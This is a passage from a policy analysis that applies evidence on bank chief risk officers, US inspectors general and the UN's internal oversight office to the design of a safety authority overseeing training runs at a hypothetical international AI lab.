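
Aebi and colleagues produced the most direct evidence on reporting lines. They compared the governance of 372 US banks in 2006 with the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank in the sample lost 38 per cent of its value. Smaller banks did not publish enough detail about the CRO's reporting line, so the analysis of reporting lines covers only 85 larger banks.

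The CRO reported to the board in seven of the 85 banks and to the chief executive in six. The other 72 fell into neither group. After adjustment for size, capital, lending and other characteristics, the shares of banks whose CRO reported to the board kept about 24 percentage points more of their starting value than those of the 72. Where the CRO reported to the chief executive, the shares lost about 28 points more than those of the 72. Profits relative to shareholders' equity showed the same pattern, and so did share returns after an adjustment for how each bank had fared in the 1998 crisis.

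These differences are large, but they come from only thirteen banks. If one of the six banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive had lost 60 points more than the rest for some unrelated reason, it would have lowered that group's simple average by ten points. A cautious bank might also both give its CRO access to the board and avoid the worst mortgages, in which case the reporting line would reflect the bank's caution rather than cause it. Economists try to address this problem with an "instrument", something that changes the reporting line but has no other connection with a bank's losses, but Aebi and colleagues write that no valid one was available.

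Their other results complicate the case for a direct line. Having the CRO on the bank's executive board had no significant relationship with share returns. Banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one, unless the committee met often. In the first regression on the 85 banks, having a committee was associated with returns about 31 points lower, and each meeting per year with returns about 5 points higher, so a committee had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the difference. The average committee met four times. The link between meetings and returns could mean that frequent meetings helped, or that better-run banks held more of them. Only about 20 banks had a committee, so the exact threshold deserves little weight.

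Among the 372 banks, those with more directors who were independent or had a financial background had lower returns, although the relationship was significant only in some regressions. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to take risks that promised shareholders higher returns. This explanation complicates their result on reporting lines, because a CRO at such a bank would be reporting to directors who favored those risks.

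The study concludes that the chief executive and the CRO should have equal rank and ideally both report to the board. US rules instead require the CRO to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The study compared CROs who reported to the chief executive with CROs who reported to the board, so it offers no direct evidence on reporting to both.

### Banks with a powerful risk officer

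Ellul and Yerramilli measured the strength of the whole risk function. The first draft covered 74 bank holding companies, and the final version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, covers 72, with data on their risk management from 1994 to 2009. Its index combines six items:

- whether the bank had a CRO or an equivalent;
- whether the CRO was an executive officer;
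- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives;
- the CRO's pay, without shares and options, as a proportion of the chief executive's total pay;
- whether any independent member of the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average.

Principal component analysis, a statistical method, weights the items by how they vary together, so nobody has to decide how much pay should count relative to rank. The main outcome is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 per cent across the sample.

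Banks that scored higher on the index before the crisis had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans and better returns. From 1995 to 2010, a bank also tended to have lower tail risk in the year after its own score rose. Permanent differences between banks, such as a cautious founder or a quiet regional market, cannot explain this pattern.

The pay item relies partly on estimates, because US companies have to disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the CRO was among those five in only about a fifth of the observations. For the others, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the CRO earned slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive. Where a bank had no CRO, they used the chief financial officer's pay if it was available. The assumption probably overstates the pay of weak risk officers, which should make a relationship between the index and risk harder to find. Ellul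 and Yerramilli also cite research by Keys and others, who found lower default rates on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay.

Ellul and Yerramilli's index does not include the CRO's reporting line. In their 2010 draft, they recorded whether the managers' own risk committee reported to the board or to the chief executive, but left this out of their main index because they found no information for slightly over a quarter of the observations. Their result therefore supports giving a risk officer rank and pay and having an active, experienced committee, but it does not show how much a reporting line adds.

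It is also uncertain whether strong risk officers caused the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli consider that a risky bank might hire a stronger officer to keep its risks in check, or that a bank's culture might determine both, so that aggressive banks take large risks and keep their officers weak. They looked at how banks responded to the Russian financial crisis of 1998 and found more support for the cultural explanation. Banks with high tail risk in that year had weaker risk functions over the following decade, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did.

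Further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk did not fully explain the relationship. But Ellul and Yerramilli believe that both mechanisms matter in practice and are very hard to separate. The 1998 result is discouraging for anyone who expects organisations to learn from near misses, because the banks that most needed a stronger risk officer were apparently the least likely to appoint one.

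### Banks that had to appoint a risk officer

Studying a legal requirement helps avoid this problem, because the requirement applies even to banks that would not have chosen to appoint a CRO. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that had to add a CRO or a risk committee after Dodd-Frank with large banks that already had one. If adding a CRO or committee reduced risk, risk should have fallen more at the banks that had to add one.

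Risk fell at both kinds of bank after 2010, and forced appointments did not make it fall further. In one set of results, the daily volatility of share prices after forced CRO appointments was higher than the comparison predicted, by 23 per cent of its typical level. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, which weakens the evidence that the appointments did harm. Banks that already had risk officers or committees had seen larger increases in risk during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterwards.

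The numbers were again very small, because 19 of the 23 banks above the $50 billion threshold already had a CRO when the law passed and only four had to appoint one. The researchers also planned to compare CROs at banks just above and just below the threshold, but too few banks were close enough to it.

The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2024), reached the same conclusion. Their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, reports 120 statistical tests of CROs and risk committees, using five measures of risk and data up to 2018. Risk fell significantly in 3 per cent of the tests, rose significantly in 14 per cent and did not change significantly in the other 83 per cent. Because the tests reuse the same banks, they amount to far fewer than 120 separate pieces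 of evidence.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues recorded only whether a bank had an executive with "risk" in the title. They also wanted to check whether CROs met the legal requirements, but could not tell from company documents whether a CRO had the necessary expertise or really reported to both the chief executive and the committee. The study therefore provides evidence about creating the post but does not show what effect dual reporting has.

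Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, found that between 1995 and 2010 banks took more risk, measured by their use of derivatives, after hiring a CRO. Balasubramanyan and colleagues summarise the paper as attributing this partly to "moral licensing", in which people feel freer to take risks because their organisation has done something responsible. For example, a trader may worry less about a position because the bank has a CRO to manage risk.

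### Why the results differ

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aebi and colleagues | Banks whose CRO reported to the board (7) or the chief executive (6), against 72 others | Better returns in the crisis with the board, worse with the chief executive |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 banks with stronger or weaker risk functions | Lower tail risk with a stronger function |
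| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 4 banks that had to add a CRO, against 19 that already had one | No consistent effect on risk |
| Pernell, Jung and Dobbin | Banks before and after they appointed a CRO | More use of derivatives |

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers studied different things. Every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a CRO or an equivalent by 2008, so the existence of the post could not explain why some fared better than others that year. The banks differed in the officer's rank and pay and in the committee. If a CRO needs that standing to restrain anyone, a law that only produces more CROs could easily have no effect. Balasubramanyan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for their result, though they wonder whether closely supervised banks could get away with appointing a powerless officer.

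If Pernell, Jung and Dobbin's explanation is right, a powerless CRO might even do harm, because traders and directors would relax knowing the bank had a risk officer, even though the officer could not restrain them. In the invented lab, a safety authority without influence could reassure the council enough that it stopped asking its own questions about training runs.

The finding on derivatives also fits part of Ellul and Yerramilli's data, in which banks with larger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk functions. Ellul and Yerramilli take this as a sign that riskier businesses need more control, while Pernell, Jung and Dobbin think the officers contributed to the growth in derivatives. Both could be right, because a bank might hire a strong risk officer when it plans to trade more, and then trade more because it trusts the officer. Its total use of derivatives would rise even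 if the officer prevented the positions most likely to ruin it.

It also matters whether a bank chose to have a CRO. A board that gives its CRO high pay and a direct line probably already wants to hear about risk, whereas the four banks in the Dodd-Frank comparison had no CRO until a regulator required one. The lab resembles those four banks, because its director-general would have a safety authority at the member states' insistence. But the states could write the rank, pay and access of the authority's head into the founding agreement, and the study of forced appointments did not measure any of these.

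The four studies provide reasonable support for giving a risk officer high standing, but only slight support for any particular reporting line. More US data may not help much, because the largest banks must now all use the same dual arrangement, which leaves researchers little variation to compare. All four studies measure outcomes for the bank, mostly through its share price. A dangerous training run could harm people who have no connection with the lab, and a risk officer who protects an organisation from losses may not protect outsiders equally well.

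### Failures despite a risk officer

JPMorgan Chase had a board risk committee and a CRO when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* points out. The London investment office that made the trades also had its own CRO and risk organisation. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told a Senate committee that this office had misinformed senior management. A risk officer inside a trading unit depends on that unit for information, and an error there can reach both the chief executive and the board uncorrected.

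Silicon Valley Bank, which lent mainly to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its bonds and depositors rushed to withdraw their money. *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve, 2023) found that the bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while interest rates were rising quickly. Federal rules required a company of its size to have one. The vacancy left the board's risk committee without a chief risk officer to tell it that management's view of interest rates was too optimistic.

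The vacancy was probably not the main cause of the failure. The bank had bought most of its long-dated bonds in 2020 and 2021, when it had a CRO. The Federal Reserve also found that when the bank's models showed too much interest-rate risk, management changed the models' assumptions, which lowered the measured risk but not the actual risk. Senior executives' pay included no measure of risk.

But the vacancy showed that the rule, which requires a company to appoint a CRO, doesn't limit how long the post may stay empty. A vacancy would be a worse problem for the lab. If only the safety head can approve a training run, a vacancy stops every large run, and the director-general will press for an acting head at once. The founding agreement would need to name a deputy in advance or let the council choose the acting head. If the director-general picks one in a hurry, that person may approve the run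 that the previous head refused.

Credit Suisse had a CRO when it lost about $5.5 billion on Archegos Capital Management, a private investment firm that defaulted in March 2021. The bank had earned roughly $17.5 million from Archegos in the previous year. Its board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. In their *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), the investigators found no fraud but blamed both the business and the risk staff who were supposed to challenge it.

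Archegos had repeatedly exceeded the bank's risk limits, and both business and risk staff knew it. A committee of senior staff from both groups discussed the client in September 2020 and again in early March 2021, but the bank did not obtain enough collateral. The warnings did not reach the top of the bank until the default was close. The CRO's line to the board helped little, because the people who knew about the problem worked several levels below the CRO and treated it as something to negotiate with a valued client.

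The lab could suffer the same failure if a team leader in the safety authority decided that the February test results needed another month of discussion with the engineers. One remedy is to set thresholds in advance and send any result beyond them to the safety head and the council's committee within a few days, whatever the team leader thinks. Management might get round such a rule by changing the tests or thresholds, much as Silicon Valley Bank revised its models, so the committee would also need to approve those changes.

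## Reporting to both an agency head and a legislature: US inspectors general

A US inspector general (IG) heads the audit and investigation office of a government agency and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. A bank's chief risk officer also has two superiors, but both belong to the same company. Members of Congress, by contrast, do not work for the agency head, and many belong to a rival party.

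### General supervision without a veto

In 1976, after congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, a House committee recommended putting the department's audits and investigations under a single official who would report to the Secretary and run no programmes. Congress created the post, and two years later the Inspector General Act created 12 inspectors general (IGs) at other agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), 70 federal bodies now have an IG established by law. The president appoints half with the Senate's consent, and agency heads appoint the other half.

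An IG must "report to and be under the general supervision of" the agency head, according to the text reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 4*. The head may delegate this supervision to the deputy, but neither may stop the IG from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation. The IG must also keep both the head and Congress "fully and currently informed" of serious problems and of progress in correcting them. An agency head can therefore ask for an audit, dispute its findings and complain about its timing, but cannot order the IG to drop it.

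The Senate committee that reported on the 1978 bill thought this would remove the conflict of interest of managers controlling audits of their own programmes. It removes less of that conflict for the 35 IGs appointed by the agency head.

Somebody also has to enforce the ban on stopping an inquiry. Meeks and Shaheen (2026), two senior Democrats in Congress, quoted the ban in a July 2026 letter to the Secretary of State. They understood that the Secretary had sent a cable telling the IG of the US Agency for International Development to stop overseeing foreign aid programmes. The cable was already a year old. As members of the minority party, they could demand an explanation but could not call a committee hearing themselves.

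### How a finding reaches Congress

Suppose an IG's auditors discover that an agency has been paying a contractor for work nobody checked. Under the act (govinfo, *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*), the IG sends any document recommending corrective action to the agency head and the responsible committees of Congress. The IG must post the document online within three days of giving the agency head the final version, unless another law forbids disclosure.

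Management then decides what to do about the finding and sends its comments. If the comments take more than 60 days, the IG has to list the audit in its next semiannual report, which covers the six months ending in March or September. The report also includes recommendations the agency has not carried out and important management decisions the IG disagrees with.

The IG gives the agency head the report for October to March by 30 April. The head has 30 days to send it to Congress and may add comments but not alter it. The public must have access within another 60 days. By this route, the October finding could take until the end of May to reach Congress and until late July to reach the public.

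Since 2016, IGs have had to send their recommendations directly to the committees, so the semiannual report is no longer Congress's main source of news and is more useful as a record of how the agency responded. The report must describe any agency attempt to interfere with the IG, including budget constraints meant to limit the office and significant delays in providing information. An agency head who has obstructed the IG must therefore forward the IG's account of the obstruction to Congress.

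The law allows about 120 days for reports to become public, so an agency head can take twice as long as usual without missing a deadline. Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* found that reports for the six months to September 2025 became public after 106 days, compared with an average of 53 days from 2020 to 2024. A 43-day government shutdown probably caused some of the delay.

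### The seven-day letter

The act has a faster procedure for "particularly serious or flagrant" problems. The IG reports the problem to the agency head immediately, and the head must send the report to Congress within seven calendar days, adding any comments but leaving the report unaltered. In the invented lab, a similar rule would have brought the February finding to the council before the March run, while a semiannual report might not have arrived until the end of May.

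IGs have rarely used this procedure. *Inspectors General* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, drew mainly on a survey of 62 IGs. According to Federal News Network, GAO found that only one IG had issued a seven-day letter in the three years from fiscal year 2008. No IG issued one between 1990 and the middle of 1998. The Department of Transportation's IG told Congress in 2012 that, since January 2009, the office had sent no seven-day letters and reported no other serious problems through the same procedure (DOT OIG, 2012).

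GAO's explanation, quoted in beSpacific's *GAO Report* (2011), is that IGs and agencies generally resolve such problems before a letter becomes necessary. Darrell Issa, who chaired the House oversight committee, complained in 2012 that IGs used the letter as a last resort to pressure agency leaders, which left Congress uninformed while the two sides negotiated. He asked IGs to tell Congress "much earlier" (Government Executive, 2012). In serious national security cases, he wanted them to notify the chairs and senior minority members of the relevant committees.

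The small number of letters could mean that the threat works or that nobody takes it seriously. Suppose that fixing a problem would cost an agency head F in money and embarrassment. If the IG sends a letter, Congress takes up the matter with probability r, and the head then loses H. The head will fix the problem quietly if

F < rH.

With F = 2, r = 0.5 and H = 10, the expected loss from a letter is 5, so the head fixes the problem and the IG doesn't need to write. If r falls to 0.1, the expected loss is 1, and the head prefers to do nothing. But the IG then has little reason to send a letter, because Congress will probably ignore it and it will damage relations with the head. An observer would count no letters in either case.

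IGs sent no letters between 1990 and the middle of 1998, even though the president's party controlled both houses of Congress only in 1993 and 1994. Party loyalty alone therefore does not explain the record. The lack of letters fits GAO's explanation, but it would also fit a general reluctance among IGs to accuse the people they work with every day.

### Agency heads who may stop an inquiry

Congress made exceptions for some agencies that handle military, intelligence or law enforcement secrets. The provisions for the Defense and Treasury Secretaries appear on govinfo, the Attorney General's on CounselStack, and the Energy Secretary's in PolicyRisk's *Title 5, Government Organization and Employees*. The Homeland Security Secretary has a similar power.

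| Agency head | Power | Grounds | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Defense | Stop an audit or investigation from starting, continuing or finishing | National security | The IG sends Congress a statement |
| Treasury Secretary and Attorney General | Stop an audit or investigation from continuing or finishing | Disclosure of sensitive information, or significant harm to national interests | The head gives notice and reasons |
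| Secretary of Homeland Security | Limit access to records or end an inquiry | Disclosure of sensitive information, national security, or significant harm to US interests | The Secretary gives the IG written reasons, and the IG tells the president and Congress |
| Energy Secretary | Block access to certain nuclear and intelligence data | National security | The IG sends Congress a statement within 30 days |

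GAO's *Statutory Authorities to Prohibit Inspector General Activities* (2009) answered a request from members of Congress who feared that agency heads might misuse these powers. The notice requirement is meant to discourage misuse, because an agency head who wants to block an embarrassing audit has to give a reason that Congress will see. At Homeland Security, the IG also tells Congress whether the reason is a good one.

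Recent events at that department suggest that an agency head can use such a power as a threat without triggering the notice. Duckworth (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote in February that no Homeland Security Secretary had ever invoked the power, but that the department's general counsel had repeatedly reminded the IG's staff of it. The general counsel had also asked for a list of every active audit, inspection and investigation. The department replied that the Secretary, Kristi Noem, held this power under existing law, according to a report posted by Sen. Tammy Duckworth's office (2026).

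The department's IG, Joseph Cuffari, described the request in a letter to Congress on 2 March. Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, attached it to a letter of his own. Cuffari wrote that Noem wanted the list, which would include criminal investigations, to consider whether to end any of them. He had never received written notice from any Secretary invoking the power.

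Duckworth suspected that the reminders had already deterred the IG, who had not quickly opened an investigation after Border Patrol agents shot and killed a US citizen. She offered no direct evidence, and an IG may have other reasons to wait. But if she was right, the reminders deterred an investigation without anyone giving the written reasons that the law requires when the power is used. A joint lab that let its director-general halt a safety review on security grounds could reduce this problem by requiring a report to the council whenever the director-general threatened to use that power.

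### What Congress can do that a board committee cannot

Congress is further removed from an agency's management than a board is from its executives. The Senate confirms many agency heads, but their success or failure reflects mainly on the president. Congress can question an agency's head in public, change the law or withhold money.

Congress is also a less reliable reader than an audit committee, because its members have hundreds of other subjects to follow and no duty to read a semiannual report. Even when members read one, Congress needs a majority to pass a law or cut a budget.

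On 3 March, the day after Cuffari sent his letter, Noem appeared before a Senate committee. Thom Tillis, a senator from the president's party, cited the letter and repeated a call for her resignation, according to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026). He said he would obstruct Senate business until the department answered his questions. Axios' *Republicans grill Noem over her management of DHS* (2026) reports that this meant delaying groups of nominations. Noem denied blocking the IG's investigations.

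She had left office by 25 March, when two Democratic senators called her the former Secretary in a letter to Cuffari (Welch and Blumenthal, 2026). Her departure is weak evidence of what an IG's letter can achieve, because Tillis had also attacked her over disaster spending and two fatal shootings by federal agents. But his threat shows that even one senator can put pressure on an agency. Tillis was not running for re-election, so he had less to lose than most senators by opposing his party.

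In an earlier case, in May 2025, the Education Department's acting IG, René Rocque, told congressional committees that the department was withholding documents. A protest letter quoted in Government Executive (2025) called this a clear violation of the act, but the letter came from the minority party. Public Citizen, a campaign group, lists Rocque's case among firings it considers retaliatory. If that is correct, telling Congress put Rocque in more danger and brought little protection.

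Congress can avoid some of this dependence on the current majority by ordering reports in advance. *Inspectors General Live!* (Goldsmith 2026) describes a law that requires IGs to report every quarter on overseas military operations lasting more than 60 days. In September 2026, Pentagon IG Platte Moring and two other IGs published such a report on the war with Iran. They reported that the war had caused "strategic inventory shortfalls" of munitions, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had denied. President Trump, who had appointed Moring, called the claim "mostly fake news".

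Goldsmith says Moring published the report because Congress required it. Hegseth might have tried to use his national security power to stop it, but whether that power applied is debatable, and both he and Moring would have had to tell Congress. In 2019, Trump had objected to similar reports and told the acting Secretary of Defense to stop them. The acting IG, Glenn Fine, replied that the law required him to publish them, and he continued to do so.

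The president could have dismissed Moring, so the law did not guarantee the report. But an IG who must publish on a fixed date does not have to justify raising an alarm. The lab's founding states could likewise require a safety report on a preset list of subjects before every large training run. The safety head would then have less opportunity to stay silent, and the director-general would find it harder to treat the report as a personal attack.

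### Early warning and divided loyalty

Reporting to the agency head has practical advantages. The head can stop payments to a dishonest contractor on the day the IG reports the problem, whereas Congress might take months to hold a hearing. Managers may also speak more freely to an IG who brings them problems early. Because the IG also reports to Congress, the head takes a risk by ignoring bad news. In 1978, the Senate committee foresaw tension between IGs and agency heads but thought the potential advantages would "far outweigh the potential risks".

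An IG needs the cooperation of people whose failures may end up before Congress. Johnson, Newcomer and Allison's *Balancing Independence and Positive Engagement* examines how IGs manage relations with agency management and Congress, and its foreword describes the task as a careful balance. Managers will be less willing to talk to an IG who writes to Congress about every dispute, but always trying to settle matters privately gives management time, which may be what it wants.

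Cuffari's dispute with Homeland Security illustrates the delay. He wrote to Noem on 19 December 2025 asking for help obtaining records, and the general counsel answered on 30 January. Cuffari reported the dispute to Congress on 2 March, 73 days after writing to Noem. A safety head who gave the lab's director-general the same time to respond to the February finding would not report to the council until late April or May, well after the planned start of the training run.

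Members of Congress also ask IGs to investigate particular matters. Duckworth had asked Cuffari to examine every use of force in the administration's deportation operations, and by her account he refused. An IG who accepts every such request spends the office's time on partisan disputes, but one who refuses them may look too close to the agency. The lab's safety head could face similar demands from council members whose governments disagree about how fast the lab should move.

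An IG with two superiors can also escape discipline from both. In 2024, a panel made up mostly of other IGs substantiated allegations that Cuffari had abused his authority and engaged in substantial misconduct. The allegations mostly concerned an outside investigation into former employees who had questioned his qualifications. According to Government Executive, the panel recommended action "up to and including removal", but President Biden did not discipline him. Cuffari was therefore still in office two years later, when he complained about a different administration. That complaint has to be judged separately from his record.

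### The dispute over control of IGs in 2026

The question of whether IGs belong to the executive branch became more urgent after the president dismissed many of them in January 2025. According to reports noted by the Congressional Research Service, some IG offices now have political appointees in management posts that used to go to career staff. A March 2026 executive order also placed IGs on an anti-fraud task force alongside administration officials.

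There is a reasonable argument for this closer involvement. Large-scale fraud in pandemic relief programmes persuaded officials of both parties that IGs should help prevent fraud before the money goes out, and the Biden administration had also included IGs in meetings on new programmes. But an IG who helps design fraud controls may later have to audit them, which is the conflict the Australian experiment examined.

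The dispute in Congress has centred on the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, which trains IGs' staff, recommends candidates for vacant posts and investigates alleged misconduct by IGs. Its members elect an IG as chair, although a White House budget official serves as executive chair. In September 2026, the House Oversight Committee advanced a bill that would abolish the council and let the White House oversee IGs, according to *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) by the campaign group American Oversight. In *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* (2026), the Project On Government Oversight, another campaign group, urged Congress to reject the bill.

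The bill's supporters have a fair complaint about the council's record. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote in a July letter that the council had completed five misconduct investigations between October 2020 and March 2025, none within the legal limit of 150 days. But giving the White House this job would put IGs under the supervision of the people who choose and direct the agency heads. An IG could still send reports to Congress, but both the agency head and the person judging the IG's conduct would answer to the president.

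Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*, presents reforms to the council proposed by its former leaders as a way to preserve IGs' independence. Lerner (2026), in *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs*, describes IGs as caught between the executive branch's priorities and their legal independence. On this view, the conflict comes from the design of the post as well as from one administration's behaviour. The 1978 act made IGs part of the agencies they audit and relied on agency heads to tolerate their reports to Congress.

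Federal News Network's *Focus on how a ‘good’ inspector general performs* (2026) proposes assessing IGs by concrete performance measures, though it acknowledges that this would not solve everything. Such measures could make it harder to dismiss a competent IG on a pretext and easier to remove a poor one, but much would depend on who chose them. The Project On Government Oversight has argued that the figures IGs must already publish, such as the value of costs they disallow, measure their output more than its results. A safety authority judged in a similar way might get credit for completing reviews but not for preventing an accident by refusing approval.

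## Appointment and a fixed term without renewal

Most US inspectors general serve without a fixed term. By contrast, the head of the United Nations Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) serves a five-year term that cannot be renewed. OIOS audits and investigates the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff under the Secretary-General.

A single term keeps the hope of reappointment from influencing the safety head's decisions. Suppose the safety head in the invented lab has a renewable term that ends in December, and the director-general advises the council on renewal. A head who refuses the March training run knows that the refusal could hurt their chances of renewal, even if the director-general never mentions it. The council could then choose someone else without anyone alleging misconduct or giving a reason.

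Pressure on an official seeking reappointment is sometimes public. In July 2026 the UN General Assembly, where each member state has one vote, voted on whether to give Volker Türk a second four-year term as High Commissioner for Human Rights. Türk had criticised Russia's war in Ukraine and Israel's conduct in Gaza, and had called for investigations into deaths in US immigration custody. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Russia, Israel and the United States strongly opposed him, and the United States threatened to reassess its funding. The Assembly rejected an American motion to delay the vote by a week and a Russian proposal to keep Türk only until the end of December (Xinhua, *UN General Assembly approves reappointment of Volker Türk as UN human rights*, 2026). It then reappointed him by 144 votes to 10, with 13 abstentions.

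Türk evidently didn't keep quiet to protect his second term, and he got it anyway, so a renewable term does not silence everyone. But a more cautious commissioner who had said little about Gaza might have had an easier vote, and few people would have noticed what had gone unsaid.

In the earlier decision rule, a single term lowers L, the head's loss if management punishes candour. Suppose L is 10, made up of 5 for a second term, 3 for a good next job and 2 for pleasant relations with colleagues. With q = 0.4, the expected loss from candour is 4, which exceeds the 3 on the other side of the rule, so the head stays quiet. A ban on renewal removes the 5, so the expected loss falls to 2 and the head reports. But a head who has to leave after five years will need another job, and may care about it more than one who expected to stay for ten. If the next job now accounts for 6, L is 8 and the expected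 loss is 3.2, so the head again stays quiet.

### How the UN chooses the head

The General Assembly created OIOS in July 1994 with resolution 48/218 B. The Secretary-General appoints the head after consulting member states, and the Assembly must approve the choice. The term is five years "without possibility of renewal", according to the Secretary-General's bulletin that put the resolution into effect, *Establishment of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (United Nations, 1994). The Secretary-General can remove the head only for cause and with the Assembly's approval.

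The draft resolution costed in *Programme budget implications of the draft resolution* (United Nations, 1994) required the head to be an expert in accounting, auditing, financial analysis and investigations, management, law or public administration. That list is broad enough to admit a career manager who has never done an audit. As a general rule, a new head should also not come from the same country as the last one, which stops a government from treating the post as its own.

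The new post had the rank of Under-Secretary-General, the same as the heads of the departments that OIOS reviews. The head of the previous oversight office ranked one grade lower, and the staff estimated the net cost of the upgrade at $17,400. The upgrade was good value if the research on bank risk officers is right about the importance of rank.

Consultation can be fairly limited. In 2019 Secretary-General António Guterres consulted the chairs of the regional groups of member states, then told the Assembly that he intended to appoint Fatoumata Ndiaye of Senegal, according to the United Nations announcement *Ms. Fatoumata Ndiaye of Senegal*. The Assembly received only her name, so it could have refused her but could not have chosen a candidate more awkward for management.

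Ndiaye had worked for the UN since 1995. She had run internal audit at OIOS, then audit and investigations at UNICEF, the UN children's fund, and then became UNICEF's deputy executive director for management. An insider knows where to look for problems but will also come across former colleagues in her work. Carman Lapointe, who became head of OIOS in 2010, had been the World Bank's auditor general and had fewer such ties.

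A fixed term does not help if management chose the head for being agreeable. If anything, it makes the choice matter more, because the organisation keeps that head for five years. The lab's council could reduce this risk by advertising the post, drawing up the shortlist itself and letting the director-general comment on it. Council members who want fast progress may still prefer an agreeable candidate, but the director-general would not be choosing their own reviewer.

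Staggered terms also help somewhat, because a director-general has less to gain from appointing a compliant safety head who will mostly oversee someone else. For example, UN Secretary-General António Guterres steps down in December 2026, so a safety head he appointed that year would spend almost the whole term overseeing his successor.

### Operational independence under the Secretary-General's authority

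The July 1994 draft gave OIOS "independence under the authority of the Secretary-General". The final resolution changed this to "operational independence". The added word is fairly accurate, because OIOS decides what to audit, inspect or investigate and can start without anyone's clearance. The Secretary-General may request work but may not forbid it. OIOS staff also have a right to prompt access to people, records and premises.

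If managers reject a recommendation, the head of OIOS takes it to the Secretary-General, who makes the final decision. The Secretary-General also decides whether to discipline anyone after an investigation. The stated purpose of OIOS is to help him carry out his own oversight duties, and the resolution cites Article 97 of the UN Charter, which makes him the organisation's chief administrative officer.

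When the UN General Assembly first reviewed OIOS, in December 1999, it interpreted the office's operational independence narrowly. Its *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolution 48/218 B* (2000) emphasised that this independence relates to the performance of oversight functions, and that the UN's ordinary rules cover the recruitment and promotion of OIOS staff. It also told OIOS not to propose changes to mandates that governments had approved. Twenty years later, the Assembly's *Review of the implementation of General Assembly resolutions* (2020) called the office's independence and objectivity "vital" but kept the office under the Secretary-General's authority.

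Some of the office's strongest protections came from Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then Secretary-General, rather than from the Assembly. A note at the end of the 1994 bulletin lists the passages copied from the resolution. The list includes the general authority to start, carry out and report on any action OIOS thinks necessary, but not the ban on prohibiting an inquiry, the freedom from prior clearance or the detailed right of access. A later Secretary-General could presumably replace the bulletin, since the 1994 bulletin itself replaced two from the year before.

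This arrangement suits an auditor better than an approver. If the lab copied it, the safety head could examine the smaller model without permission and recommend a three-month delay, but the director-general would make the final decision. The founding agreement would have to give that decision to the council instead.

### How findings reach the General Assembly

OIOS says in *Who we are* that it has two reporting lines, one to the Assembly and one to the Secretary-General. Most of what it writes goes first to the managers concerned, who can respond. Reports on how the UN uses its resources go to the Secretary-General, who must make them available to the Assembly unchanged but may attach comments. The Secretary-General also forwards an annual report on the same terms.

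The 1994 bulletin sets out what the annual report must contain. Besides serious problems and unfinished corrections, it must cover:

- recommendations that the Secretary-General rejected, with his reasons;
- important management decisions with which OIOS disagrees;
- every refusal of information or assistance;
- the head's view on whether the office has enough resources.

This is close to the semiannual report of a US inspector general, which an agency head must also forward unaltered. But the bulletin sets no deadline for forwarding anything and has no equivalent of the seven-day letter, so a Secretary-General who held back a report for a few months would not clearly be breaking a rule.

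The number of reports is another obstacle. The head of OIOS presents them in person to the Assembly's Fifth Committee, which deals with administration and budgets. In 2024 Ndiaye told the committee that OIOS had issued 252 oversight reports with 706 recommendations in the year to June, excluding peace operations, according to a UN meeting summary. Diplomats will not read 252 reports, so they rely on what the head chooses to stress.

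### Six heads and two departures from the rule

OIOS has had few enough heads to check each one against the five-year rule.

| Head | Country | In office | Time served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karl Paschke | Germany | November 1994 to November 1999 | 5 years |
| Dileep Nair | Singapore | April 2000 to April 2005 | 5 years |
| Inga-Britt Ahlenius | Sweden | July 2005 to July 2010 | 5 years |
| Carman Lapointe | Canada | September 2010 to September 2015 | 5 years |
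| Heidi Mendoza | Philippines | Late 2015 to October 2019 | About 4 years |
| Fatoumata Ndiaye | Senegal | From October 2019, with a term extended to October 2026 | 7 years by the end of the extension |

The first four heads served the full term set by the resolution, but their successors did not always start on time. The post was vacant for about five months after Paschke left.

Mendoza left roughly a year early. The Assembly appointed her on 12 October 2015, according to *Appointment of the Under Secretary-General for Internal Oversight Services* (UN General Assembly, 2015), and approved Ndiaye as her successor on 17 October 2019. The United Nations' *Fatoumata Ndiaye* records Guterres's thanks to Mendoza for her dedicated service. Her early departure is not evidence that anyone forced her out.

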